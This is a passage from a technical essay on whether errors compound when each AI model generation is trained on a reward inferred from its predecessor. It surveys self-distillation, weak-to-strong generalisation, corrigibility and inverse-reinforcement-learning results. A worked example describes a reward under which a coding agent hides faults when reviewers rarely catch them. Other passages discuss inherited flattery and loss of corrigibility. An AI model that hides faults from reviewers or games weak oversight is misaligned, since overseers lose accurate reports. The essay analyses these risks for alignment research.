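If the weak component is mostly noise, the first few rounds help because they remove most of the noise and keep most of the signal. Ten fits remove the noise but also more than half of the signal. The real process speeds up because the data shrink while the tolerance stays the same, which makes c larger. Eventually the remaining data are smaller than the tolerance, so a flat line at zero fits well enough. A tighter tolerance delays this collapse.

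Mobahi and colleagues demonstrated the process with eleven noisy points from a sine wave. The fit improved at first, then became too flat, and collapsed after the fourth curve. They found a similar pattern in neural networks that classify small photographs. Accuracy on the original training labels fell over the rounds, while accuracy on new photographs rose and then declined. Earlier studies had stopped after one or two rounds and seen only the improvement. Tests of inferred rewards that cover only one generation could be misleading in the same way.

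Later work shows how to avoid the decline. In *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*, Pareek, Du and Oh (2024) trained each new model on a mixture of its teacher's predictions and the original labels. They chose the mixture for each round based on the final model's performance on validation data. With the best mixtures, adding rounds never makes the result worse, because a longer chain can always reproduce a shorter one's result. In one favourable family of linear regression problems, several rounds gave a lower error than one round, by a factor as large as the number of input variables. On real datasets, repeated self-distillation reduced the error by up to 47%.

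Most of the theoretical gain came from lower variance, so the result depended less on noise in the particular labels collected. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) likewise found that several rounds of self-distillation can remove noise from classification labels, with the largest gains for medium-sized datasets.

The original labels matter because we cannot tell from the teacher's predictions whether more smoothing would help. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, analysed linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. They proved that a student trained on the best mixture of the original labels and the teacher's predictions beats the teacher, except where a small change in the penalty would make no difference to the error. But when the penalty is too strong, the best weight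 on the teacher's predictions is negative.

Suppose the right prediction is 10, the teacher predicts 8, and a student trained only on the teacher's predictions makes the error worse by predicting 6.4. Training the student with a weight of 2 on the original labels and −1 on the teacher's predictions gives 2 × 8 − 6.4 = 9.6, which undoes most of the shrinkage. If the teacher had instead fitted too much noise, the best weight on its predictions would be positive. A developer needs labels to tell these cases apart, so a closed loop cannot reliably choose the right correction.

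These results differ from model collapse because each student receives its teacher's exact predictions on the same inputs, so no new sampling error is introduced. The closest equivalent for rewards is fitting each new reward model to the scores of the last one. Calculating a log-ratio directly from two models involves no such fitting, so any smoothing would have to come from the successor's own training.

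Smoothing also removes whatever is weak in the data, whether or not it is wrong. Suppose human raters disagree at random about minor points of style, consistently overvalue confident answers, and rarely reward a model for admitting a hidden mistake. Repeated smoothing would remove the random disagreements first, which is useful. The preference for confident answers would last longest because it is a strong pattern, while the reward for admitting mistakes could disappear almost as quickly as the disagreements. Self-distillation theory is therefore good evidence that some random errors shrink, but it also supports the concern that rarely displayed values will be lost.

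### Students that outdo their teachers

Developers often build a successor on a larger or newer base model, so it may have knowledge that its teacher lacks and that smoothing could not add. A stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than those labels, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. The setup was a stand-in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically closed about half the gap between that model's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reached when trained on correct answers.

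The proposed explanation is that the large model has already learned a great deal about the task in pretraining, and the labels mainly specify which task to do. If so, developers want the model to depart from the labels when the labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues encouraged this by adding a training term that favours confident answers even when they contradict the labels.

Whether a student can do this depends on the pattern of the errors. Suppose a supervisor mislabels 20% of answers. If the mistakes are random, correct labels outnumber wrong ones four to one in any group of similar answers, and a student that learns the majority pattern will be more accurate than its supervisor. If the mistakes are all on confident but false answers, most labels for those answers may be wrong, and the student learns to label them correct.

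The results were much weaker on reward modelling, the task closest to inferring a reward. When Burns and colleagues trained large models to predict human preferences from a small model's labels, the large models usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the limits of training a strong model on a weak model's labels mainly to the weak model and the training objective. The weak model must be reasonably accurate on new cases, with confidence that matches its accuracy. The strong model must not train for too long, or it will overfit the weak labels and reproduce their mistakes. For regression, the paper proves that under certain assumptions the strong model beats the weak one by at least as much as the two disagree.

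With squared errors, this result has a simple geometric explanation. Let f be the truth, w the teacher's predictions and s the student's. Suppose that the student can represent f, and that it can also represent any average of two functions that it can represent. Training selects the function s that is closest to w, and then

‖w − f‖² ≥ ‖s − f‖² + ‖w − s‖²

The teacher's error is at least as large as the student's error plus the disagreement between the two. If the teacher's error is 10 and the disagreement is 4, the student's error is at most 6. The student improves because it cannot reproduce part of the teacher's error.

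The same geometry shows why repetition alone may not help. If the next student can represent the same functions, it can match s perfectly, so the disagreement is zero and nothing improves. A further gain requires a student whose limits differ in a useful way. Greater capability does not guarantee this, because a student that can represent all its teacher's errors will copy them if it trains long enough.

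Burns and colleagues trained a chain of students, each larger than the last and trained on the previous one's labels. On chess puzzles, this recovered more of the performance gap than training the largest model directly on the smallest one's labels. The result is direct evidence that errors need not compound over several steps. But every student was more capable than its teacher, and chess puzzles have definite solutions that a capable model can work out for itself.

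Values are different, because a student can learn to recognise them without learning which ones the developers want. A more capable successor may recognise flattery more reliably than its teacher did, but if the inferred reward favours flattery, this ability could help it flatter users more effectively rather than lead it to avoid flattery. Weak-to-strong generalisation is therefore most encouraging where pretraining strongly favours one answer as correct, and offers less protection where human text contains both the desired behaviour and its opposite.

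### Models that help correct their successors

Another argument is that aligned models will actively help remove errors. It grew out of alignment researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for training models that are more capable than people while keeping them aligned. Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) describes the proposal as a loop.

First, a person trains an AI assistant to imitate them. In the amplification step, the person works with many copies of the assistant and gives each one part of a larger task. The group is slow and expensive, but it makes better decisions than the person or one assistant could alone. In the distillation step, a new assistant learns to reproduce the group's decisions quickly. The person then works with copies of the new assistant, and the loop repeats. Cotra compares this with AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that uses a neural network to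 guide a search for good moves, then trains the network to predict the search's choices.

Each supervisor in this scheme is more capable than the assistant it trains, but in a chain of inferred rewards the teacher is usually no more capable than its successor.

Cotra notes that both steps, amplification and distillation, have to preserve alignment, or the errors of individual assistants could multiply. If each assistant gives a harmful answer 1% of the time, a group that relies on ten independent answers has almost a 10% chance of including a harmful one. *Prize for probable problems* (2018), in which Christiano invited criticism of the approach, lists several potentially fatal obstacles, including the possibility that amplification might magnify some kinds of error beyond control.

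Christiano's main reason for optimism is corrigibility, a model's tendency to help people notice and correct its mistakes. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) observes that an agent generally prefers to build other agents that share its preferences. If its preferences are a distorted version of what people want, the distortion will persist and may get worse. A corrigible agent instead prefers to build agents that share its overseers' preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it can tell that its overseers would want a better approximation.

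Christiano concludes that developers only have to get a model's values close enough to right for the model to be corrigible, and that later generations will then move closer still. He compares the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small misstep leads back to the path, rather than along a balance beam. Researchers call the range of starting points that lead back to the path a basin of attraction. Christiano accepts that a large enough error could take a model out of the basin, and that some small changes might too.

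This argument requires correction strong enough to keep the error below the level at which correction itself fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that each generation adds one unit of error and removes a fifth of the error it inherits. As with a 20% share of real data in Fu and colleagues' analysis, the error would level off at 5. But if models stop being corrigible once the error exceeds 4, the eighth generation would no longer be corrigible.

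Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018), in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, doubts that alignment would survive the repeated copying. He agrees that an exact imitation of a good person would be as well aligned as that person. But he argues that exact imitation is harder than superior performance, just as it is easier to build a program that beats a great Go player than one whose moves a scholar could not tell from that player's. The scheme would therefore have to use inexact imitations, then inexact imitations of groups of those imitations, and Yudkowsky asks how quickly alignment would degrade.

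He thinks the answer depends on how the copy is inexact. A copy of Christiano that differed only in being slightly less intelligent would probably be safe. A copy that merely convinced human judges could still have flaws that they could not detect. As an example, he imagines asking an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's cube and receiving one that also uses the computer's memory to send phone signals. Testing whether the program solves the cube would not reveal the extra function.

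Yudkowsky objects that the scheme needs imitations of imitations to stay good, and that nobody has given a convincing reason to expect this. People often summarise his objection as the claim that small errors accumulate, but he does not calculate a rate of accumulation or show that it must happen.

In replies published alongside the criticism, Christiano agrees that exact imitation is implausible. He expects imperfect copies to make plenty of mistakes, but wants those mistakes to make them less competent, not misaligned. He thinks misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, not from inexact copying alone, and he aims to improve capability without creating those pressures. He would also have a more capable overseer examine each model, with some access to its internal workings.

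This defence carries over poorly to inferred rewards. Training a successor to maximise an imperfect reward creates the kind of optimisation pressure Christiano hoped to avoid. His argument about corrigibility also concerns agents that help decide what their successors will be like, and a teacher has no such role when a developer infers a reward from its behaviour. The teacher's willingness to accept correction affects the successor only if the scores the developer calculates from that behaviour capture it. If they do not, the chain resembles Christiano's contrasting case, in which an agent passes on its distorted preferences.

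A developer could give the teacher a larger role, for example by asking it to look for faults in the inferred reward or to identify cases that people should decide. In 2026 Anthropic studied a related idea, whether AI agents could carry out post-training to reduce failures such as deception, flattery and compliance with attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic chose these failures partly because public benchmarks can measure many of them. Such agents can use the benchmarks to check whether a correction has succeeded, so they do not work in a closed loop.

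Another approach builds corrigibility into the reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes an agent that predicts how much reward it would receive if it could block an update to its goals without giving anything up. If it accepts the update, its reward is based on that prediction, so it has no incentive to resist. The paper also describes a version that extends corrigibility to any agents the first one creates. This supports the view that corrigibility can pass from one model to the next, at least when designers specify the reward directly. A reward inferred from ordinary behaviour could easily omit corrigibility, because people seldom try to change a model's goals during its everyday work.

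Even a cooperative model may be unable to find the most important errors. Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, compares the problem to designing a new kind of cargo ship with only a lake for testing. The builders can fix every leak they find there, but they can't know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear unless they also understand how the ocean differs from the lake. Gillen argues that AI developers lack the equivalent understanding, and that a model trying to help them would mostly be guessing too. Training against a visible fault can also hide the symptom without removing the cause.

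Gillen concludes that repeated correction is almost certain to fail for highly capable AI. This depends on his judgement about how such systems will work, and he acknowledges that his estimates are very rough. It is harder to dismiss the narrower point that people and models can deliberately correct only the errors they can detect.

### What each argument supports

The arguments in this section support claims of different strength. Consider a reward that consistently overvalues confident answers and also contains random scoring errors:

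| Claim | Bias towards confident answers | Random scoring errors | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors do not grow | Stays the same | Stay the same | Li and colleagues, if optimisation is exact |
| Random errors average out | Stays about the same | Shrink | Mobahi and colleagues, for the first few rounds; Burns and colleagues, if the student is more capable |
| Systematic errors are corrected | Shrinks | May also shrink | Christiano, if models stay corrigible and someone can detect the bias |

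The claim that random errors average out has the most experimental support. But averaging does not remove errors that point in the same direction every time, and the strongest argument for compounding is about those errors. Weak-to-strong generalisation can correct some of them, when the successor cannot reproduce the error or has strong knowledge that contradicts it. Otherwise, someone has to notice the error and change the reward. Christiano's argument gives a reason to hope that models would help with this, but it has much less experimental support than the other arguments. It also applies least to a procedure in which the teacher only supplies behaviour to copy.

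## What the inferred reward captures and what it misses

Every argument so far depends on what passes from one generation to the next. An inferred reward might capture what the developers wanted, reproduce the teacher's flaws, or fit the teacher's behaviour for reasons unrelated to either. Behaviour never fully determines a reward, so the inferred reward also depends on the inference method and the situations in which the developer observes the teacher.

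### Two rewards behind the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published some of the first IRL algorithms in 2000, pointed out that even a reward of zero for every action fits any agent perfectly, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Other rewards fit too, and we cannot distinguish them by observing more of the same behaviour. This problem is called non-identifiability.

Suppose a coding agent has broken a feature and can either report the fault or hide it. A reviewer finds half of all hidden faults. Here are two invented rewards:

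| | Agent reports the fault | Agent hides it, reviewer finds it | Agent hides it, reviewer misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward B | 1 | −2 | 2 |

Reward A favours honesty, while Reward B penalises an agent caught hiding a fault and gives a bonus to one that gets away with it. But the average reward for hiding a fault is 0 under both, so they produce identical agents. With β = 1 and a reference model that picks each option half the time, both agents report 73% of faults.

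If a new reviewer finds only 10% of hidden faults, hiding a fault earns an expected 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 2 = 1.6 under reward B. An agent trained on reward B for this setting reports 35% of faults, while one trained on reward A still reports 73%. With a stricter reviewer who finds 90% of hidden faults, the agent trained on reward B reports 93% of faults and looks like the more honest of the two.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly what can't be inferred about a reward from behaviour. If an agent chooses better actions more often according to a known formula, its behaviour determines the reward except for two kinds of change. The first moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the average, which is how reward B differs from reward A. The second adds a bonus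 for entering each state and subtracts it on leaving, which cancels out over a whole run apart from a constant set by the starting point. If the developer has only samples of the behaviour, they also can't determine the reward in states the agent never visits.

This freedom is harmless while the environment stays the same, because training on any of these rewards produces the same agent. It becomes a serious problem when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues proved that whatever values we choose for the actions whose consequences have changed, some reward produces those values in the new environment and still fits the old behaviour. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's outcome, as reward B does.

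Plain text generation avoids most of this ambiguity. Adding a token to a text has only one result, so there are no outcomes to average over, and the bonuses cancel as the values did in Li and colleagues' sum. Only the constant for each prompt and the scale remain unknown. The ambiguity returns when a model uses tools or deals with people, because the same action can then have different results.

Observing the teacher in more than one environment helps distinguish between possible rewards. In the example, reporting rates under two reviewers are enough to tell reward A from reward B. A developer with the teacher's weights can also compute log-ratios directly in the new setting, which reflect the teacher's actual behaviour there, whereas a separate reward model fitted to old behaviour has to extrapolate.

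Skalse and colleagues found that a teacher's noisy comparisons can identify its reward more precisely than error-free ones, provided the noise follows the assumed formula. When choices are noisy, how often the better option wins shows how much better it is, while error-free choices show only which option is better. If training makes each successor more predictable, its answers will therefore reveal less about the reward behind them.

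### Mistakes that look like goals

These results assume that the developer knows how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. In practice, the developer has to guess, and this guess is called a behaviour model. Some IRL methods assume the agent always acts optimally, while others assume it chooses better options more often, with probabilities set by a fixed formula. A behaviour model that does not match the real agent is misspecified.

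Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mismatches between an agent's assumed and real behaviour are safe. No mismatch is safe if the agent is assumed to be perfectly optimal. The Boltzmann-rational model instead assumes that an action's probability rises exponentially with its value. With this model, the best behaviour under the inferred reward is still correct if the real agent takes the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. But the reward ranks all other behaviour correctly only if the formula is right apart from its temperature, which sets how random the choices are.

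That ranking matters because a KL penalty keeps a successor from reaching the best behaviour. The model of behaviour closest to KL-penalised training has a similar tolerance for error. A wrong guess about the teacher's penalty weight, β, does not change how answers rank under the inferred reward.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the size of the errors using a distance between rewards. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they are exact opposites. Under any behaviour model that responds smoothly to the reward, two rewards can be almost as far apart as possible and still produce nearly identical behaviour.

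An inferred reward can easily reverse a teacher's faint preferences, although strong ones are easy to infer correctly. For example, one teacher might choose an honest answer over a dishonest one 50.1% of the time, and another 49.9% of the time. Their rewards point in opposite directions, but 10,000 samples from each teacher would not be enough to distinguish them reliably.

The 2024 paper proves that the inferred reward can be badly wrong however small the errors about the environment, or about how much less an agent values later rewards. In the 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate had expected small errors of these kinds to do little harm.

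These are worst-case results, so they rule out a general guarantee but do not show that a typical inference goes badly. Skalse and Abate note that excluding some rewards in advance might avoid part of the problem. They are mainly concerned with human preferences, and developers know far more about how a language model's behaviour arose than about how a human's did, because they trained the model. They know exactly how a token changes the text, but much less about how the outside world will respond to an agent.

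A single set of observations is not enough to infer the behaviour model and the reward together, even with a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

If a teacher agrees with users who are wrong, its reward may favour agreement, and the teacher may be good at earning that reward. Or the reward may favour accuracy, and agreeing may be a mistake the teacher keeps making. The reward may even penalise agreement, with the teacher always doing whatever scores worst. All three explanations predict the same answers. Preferring the simplest one does not settle which is right, because reversing both the reward and the way the teacher pursues it adds very little complexity.

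Most IRL methods assume the reward favours whatever the agent does often, so the teacher's mistakes become part of the successor's reward. This is especially a problem when the successor is more capable. If a small teacher usually drops a minus sign in long calculations, a reward based on its probabilities will penalise a larger successor for keeping the sign.

Subtracting the reference model's log-probability solves part of this problem. If the reference model drops the minus sign as often as the teacher does, the mistake cancels out of the log-ratio. Mistakes the teacher learned during reward training, such as flattery that raters enjoyed, remain in it.

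### Inferring a reward from small language models

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested a full generation in which the original reward was known. They trained teachers on that reward, inferred a new reward from the teachers' text, and trained models on the inferred reward. They used two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, that already had some training in helpful and harmless conversation. The original reward came from a toxic-comment classifier.

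To infer a reward, the researchers compared toxic text from the model before reward training with non-toxic text from the teacher. The inferred reward was a weighted sum of the language model's internal numbers when it reads a text, and fitting changed only the weights in this sum. They used max-margin IRL, a method for finding the weights that put the widest gap between the two groups' scores. Fitting penalised mistakes more heavily when toxic text scored higher than non-toxic text. It ran for up to 60 rounds, each with 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic texts drawn from a pool of 1,500.

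The table gives the average and spread of toxicity after training, over 15 random seeds. Jigsaw is a collection of online comments, and RealToxicityPrompts is a set of sentence openings used to test how often a model continues with toxic text. Lower scores are better on both.

| Training | 70M, Jigsaw toxicity ratio | 70M, RealToxicityPrompts | 410M, Jigsaw toxicity ratio | 410M, RealToxicityPrompts |
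|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 0.0559 | 12.38% | 0.0677 | 23.65% |
| Original reward | 0.0419 ± 0.0035 | 6.71 ± 0.37% | 0.0608 ± 0.0056 | 22.16 ± 1.16% |
| Reward from a well-trained teacher | 0.0405 ± 0.0053 | 6.15 ± 1.02% | 0.0611 ± 0.0051 | 22.29 ± 0.55% |
| Reward from a poorly trained teacher | 0.0883 ± 0.0211 | 16.51 ± 3.24% | 0.0661 ± 0.0119 | 23.60 ± 0.46% |

The reward inferred from a well-trained teacher worked about as well as the original. Its slight advantage in the 70M model is well within the spread between runs. The results for the 410M model are less informative because even the original reward barely reduced its toxicity.

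The reward inferred from the poorly trained teacher made the 70M model 58% more toxic on Jigsaw than it had been before any reward training. The teacher's own toxicity had hardly changed during training, so comparing its text with the earlier model's provided little information for fitting the reward. The inferred reward gave one group of comments, toxic or non-toxic, an average score of about 406 and the other about 407, so optimising it was much like training on random feedback. A well-behaved model could be an equally poor source if its last round of training changed it very little.

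Joselowitz and colleagues also compared the inferred rewards with the original classifier, and report accuracies of 84% for the 70M model's reward and 89% for the 410M model's. A separate breakdown of errors on 500 test comments implies lower accuracies, about 75% and 85%. In that breakdown, the 70M model's reward correctly identified only half of the toxic comments, but training on it reduced toxicity as much as training on the original classifier.

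The larger model's reward agreed with the original classifier on 72% of the test comments. On another 14.6%, it was right and the original was wrong, which implies that the original's accuracy was about 83%. Two classifiers with these accuracies would agree on roughly 73% of comments even if their mistakes were unrelated. The inferred reward therefore seems to have captured toxicity in general, but few of the original classifier's particular errors.

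This result is encouraging for anyone worried about inherited flaws, but the experiment's design made it likely. Joselowitz and colleagues had sorted the texts by toxicity before fitting the reward, so information about the goal came from outside the teacher. Without that sorting, the fitted reward would have reflected whatever distinguished the teacher's text, including any quirks the teacher had learned from the classifier.

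The inferred rewards also responded to wording changes differently from the original reward. When the researchers rephrased a polite notice about deleting an article, the original reward rose only from 5.21 to 5.28, but the 70M model's inferred reward fell from 14.29 to 6.62 and the 410M model's fell from 18.28 to 7.75. Removing an insult from another comment raised the original reward from 1.28 to 4.13, but raised the 70M model's only from 1.37 to 1.39.

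The 60 rounds of fitting on the 70M model produced 60 versions of its reward. Eight versions separated toxic from non-toxic text about equally well, but the sizes of their scores differed. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as useful because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. But that choice depends on the developer's judgement rather than the teacher's behaviour.

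Some of the variation is harmless, but a wider reward gap between good and bad text gives the reward more weight against the KL penalty. The 60 versions are snapshots from one fitting run, so they are weaker evidence about non-identifiability than 60 separate runs would be.

The experiment covered one generation of tiny models and one narrow trait, toxicity. This trait is probably easier to infer than most values, because a single word is often enough to identify it. Admitting an unnoticed mistake involves no such telltale words, so a reward would have to depend on the whole situation to capture it.

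### Moving a weak model's reward to a stronger one

Inferred rewards have also worked on larger models and broader goals. In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024), Zhu, He and colleagues aligned a small model, took the log-ratio between its versions before and after alignment, and used it to train a larger model. Training adjusts the larger model to satisfy

γ · log( π_strong / π_strong,ref ) = log( π_weak / π_weak,ref )

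as closely as possible, up to a constant for each prompt. The subscript ref marks each model before this alignment step. If γ is 1, alignment changes the larger model's relative log-probabilities by as much as it changed the smaller one's. If γ is 0.1, it changes them ten times as much, which corresponds to a reward scale of 10. Unlike Feng and colleagues' method, which scores the successor's own answers, this one uses a fixed collection of answers.

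In one test with a known goal, they trained Qwen2-1.5B to write summaries between 20 and 30 tokens long, using a reward of 0 for a length in that range and −1 for any other. They then trained Qwen2-7B on the log-ratio from this model, and it learned to stay within the range about as well as it did with direct reinforcement learning. The larger model's summaries had a different spread of lengths from the smaller model's, which suggests that it learned the rule from the log-ratio and did not simply copy the smaller model.

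In a test on everyday dialogue scored by an AI judge, the 7B model trained on the small model's log-ratio did better than one trained directly on human preferences with Direct Preference Optimization. The method also raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 39.7% to 49.6%.

These results show that useful alignment training can carry over to a larger model, but they are weaker evidence about whether flaws do. A win rate combines everything a judge likes, so it could rise because the successor became more helpful or because it picked up a style the judge favours. The length test avoids this problem, but a rule about length has little in common with honesty or restraint.

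### Why log-ratio rewards depend on wording

A log-ratio records exactly how training changed the probability of a particular text, but it does not guarantee a sensible score for a different text with the same meaning. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem by comparing two kinds of reward model, trained from the same language models on the same preference data and with the same objective. An implicit reward model scores an answer by its log-ratio, while an explicit one applies a small added scoring layer to the language model's internal representation of the whole answer.

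In a simple test, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and researchers trained reward models to prefer four answers that expressed agreement over four that expressed disagreement. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had pushed the scores of many paraphrases in the wrong direction.

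This happens because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so making "yes" more likely can make "certainly" less likely, even though both express agreement. An explicit reward model's scores have no such constraint. If its internal representations of "yes" and "certainly" are similar, raising the score of one also raises the score of the other.

The gap was smaller on realistic data. The table shows the average percentage of answer pairs that each kind ranked correctly, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

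| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat answers | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New answers from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics answers in a different form | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

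Implicit models did worse when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, and as well or better when the subject changed, so neither kind is safer in every case.

Razin and colleagues also ruled out the plausible alternative explanation that an implicit reward model, because it is itself a language model, must be able to write good answers before it can recognise them. They tested implicit models on a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point in a network once and returning to the start. The models recognised correct routes 99.3% of the time but failed to write any.

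With β = 1, a model can score every correct answer one point above every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct answers at most 2.7-fold. If that probability starts at one in a million, it stays below three in a million. A teacher's log-ratio can therefore guide a successor towards answers that the teacher would almost never write.

These experiments trained reward models on preference data rather than extracting them from a finished teacher. Their results apply most directly to teachers trained with Direct Preference Optimization, because that method trains this kind of implicit reward. A teacher trained by reinforcement learning on its own answers has been trained on many more phrasings, which may make its log-ratio less sensitive to wording. This sensitivity is most dangerous when the successor comes from a different model family and expresses the same ideas in words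 that were rare in the teacher's training.

### Rewards that developers can inspect

A developer can check an inferred reward for faults before using it if the reward is simple enough to read. Wiliński and colleagues designed theirs to allow this, and its fitted weights show how much each named feature counts.

In one run, the inferred reward had positive weights on length for both the adult and the child audience. The researchers kept this reward fixed during training, and the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while the demonstrations averaged 532. The reward was meant to measure resemblance to the teacher, but by the end of training, a randomly chosen demonstration from the teacher scored higher than a randomly chosen answer from the trained model only 7.6% of the time.

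Refitting the reward during training, using the model's latest answers, kept the average length near 648 tokens and raised the model's win rate against the original to 85.8%, compared with 58.1% for the fixed reward. Leaving length out of the features worked nearly as well, with a win rate of 83.7% even when the reward stayed fixed. A developer who reads the weights can therefore easily remove a shortcut if it corresponds to a named feature.

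Refitting corrects only differences between the successor and the teacher. If the teacher's answers are too long, the successor will learn to write overly long answers too.

A reward may also recognise the teacher's answers without recognising good ones. Wiliński and colleagues fitted a reward to separate GPT-5.1's answers from those of another model, GPT-OSS-20B. It ranked the GPT-5.1 answer higher in 83% of random pairs for adults and 91% for children. But when they used it to choose the best of 16 answers from GPT-OSS-20B, an AI judge preferred the chosen answer to a random alternative in only 58.2% of decided comparisons. The 16 answers were often similar, which probably explains part of the gap, but a classifier can also learn features that identify the teacher's answers without making them better.

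### Which distortions enter at this step

The inference method largely determines which distortions are added. A log-ratio adds almost none on texts the developer scores with both models, but it may change with the wording even when the meaning stays the same. A fitted reward may leave out some of the teacher's accidental errors, but it can also introduce shortcuts such as relying on length.

Such shortcuts are likely to recur in every generation, because developers tend to reuse the same features, fitting method and test environment.

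Ambiguity in an inferred reward can go unnoticed for several generations and then become permanent. Suppose a developer infers reward B from an honest coding agent and trains a successor on it. While reviewers still find half of all hidden faults, the successor reports 73% of its faults, as the agent did, and no test in that environment will reveal a problem. If the developer then continues training it on reward B in an environment where reviewers find only 10% of hidden faults, it learns to hide most of them. The developer infers the next reward from that behaviour, which reward A no longer fits.

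## What repetition does to the reward's strength and to its errors

Even if a developer infers the reward exactly, the chain can drift. Each successor trains on the reward at some strength, and repetition compounds any mismatch between that strength and the teacher's. Yang and colleagues worked out where one round ends. When the reference model also serves as the anchor, the best policy for a log-ratio reward with reward scale λ satisfies

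log π(y|x) = λ · log π_T(y|x) + (1 − λ) · log π_ref(y|x)

up to a constant for each prompt. At a scale of 0.5 the successor lands halfway between the reference model and the teacher, and at 1.25 it goes a quarter of the distance beyond the teacher.

### A chain with a fixed reference

Yang and colleagues stop after one generation, but we can apply their formula again with the successor as the next teacher. Subtracting log π_ref from both sides gives

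log( π / π_ref ) = λ · log( π_T / π_ref )

so each generation multiplies the log-ratio by λ. After n generations it is λⁿ times the first teacher's.

Suppose the reference model gives a careful answer and a careless answer 50% of the time each, and the first teacher gives the careful one 80% of the time. The teacher's odds are 4 to 1, and their logarithm is 1.39. The table shows how often later models give the careful answer:

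| Generation | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 75% | 80% | 85% |
| 2 | 71% | 80% | 90% |
| 5 | 61% | 80% | 98.6% |
| 10 | 54% | 80% | over 99.9% |

If each generation multiplies the reward's strength by a factor below 1, the chain gradually returns to the reference model, undoing the alignment training. If the factor is above 1, the chain ends up giving only the answer that the first teacher's training favoured most, relative to the reference model.

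A scale of exactly 1 preserves the teacher, but nothing in the chain corrects a scale that is slightly off. Training that stops early has much the same effect as a lower scale. In Yang and colleagues' coding experiment, a student trained at a scale of 1 recovered about 95% of the teacher's improvement over the starting model. Benchmark scores are only a rough guide to log-ratios, and a gap that small could be noise. But if every generation kept 95% of the log-ratio, only about 60% would remain after ten generations.

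A developer can detect this kind of fading without human labels by measuring each model's KL divergence from the reference model. If the divergence falls, the next generation needs a higher scale. Raising the scale keeps the total amount of change constant, but the divergence does not show whether the change is still what the developers wanted.

### When the anchor moves

The calculation above assumes that every successor's KL penalty refers to the original reference model. A developer who keeps training the latest model would more naturally use that model as the anchor. The general result is then

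log π_new = log π_anchor + λ · log( π_T / π_ref )

again up to a constant for each prompt. Moving the anchor changes the outcome completely, even at a scale of 1. If the developer reapplies the first teacher's log-ratio to each new model, the odds of the careful answer multiply by 4 every time. If the developer infers a new log-ratio for each generation but still measures it from the original reference, the odds square every time:

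| Reward | Anchor | First teacher | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model's log-ratio | Original reference | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| First teacher's log-ratio, reused | Latest model | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 64 to 1 | 256 to 1 |
| Latest model's log-ratio | Latest model | 4 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 256 to 1 | 65,536 to 1 |

The middle row matches the repeated selection that Ferbach and colleagues studied. The bottom row is worse because the new reward and the anchor both include all the earlier pushes. A smaller scale slows both processes but doesn't stop them. At a scale of 0.8, reusing the first log-ratio still triples the odds each time.

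A developer who builds a successor on a new base model can avoid this problem by anchoring the successor to that base and later measuring its log-ratio from the same base. The chain then passes on only the change that alignment training made, as in the top row. The successor's behaviour also depends on the new base, so the same log-ratio can produce 80% careful answers on one base and 50% on another.

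### Adding a new error in each generation

So far the chain has only changed the strength of the first teacher's preferences. Suppose that inference or training also adds an error b to the log-odds in every generation. With the original model as both reference and anchor, the log-odds d, measured relative to that model, follow

d(n+1) = λ · d(n) + b

Starting from d(0), the result after n generations is

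d(n) = λⁿ · d(0) + b · (1 + λ + λ² + … + λⁿ⁻¹)

The first part is what remains of the original signal, and the second is the accumulated error. The table uses an error of 0.1 per generation and the same starting signal, 1.39. The last row assumes that every error favours the careless answer.

| After five generations | λ = 0.8 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0.45 | 1.39 | 4.23 |
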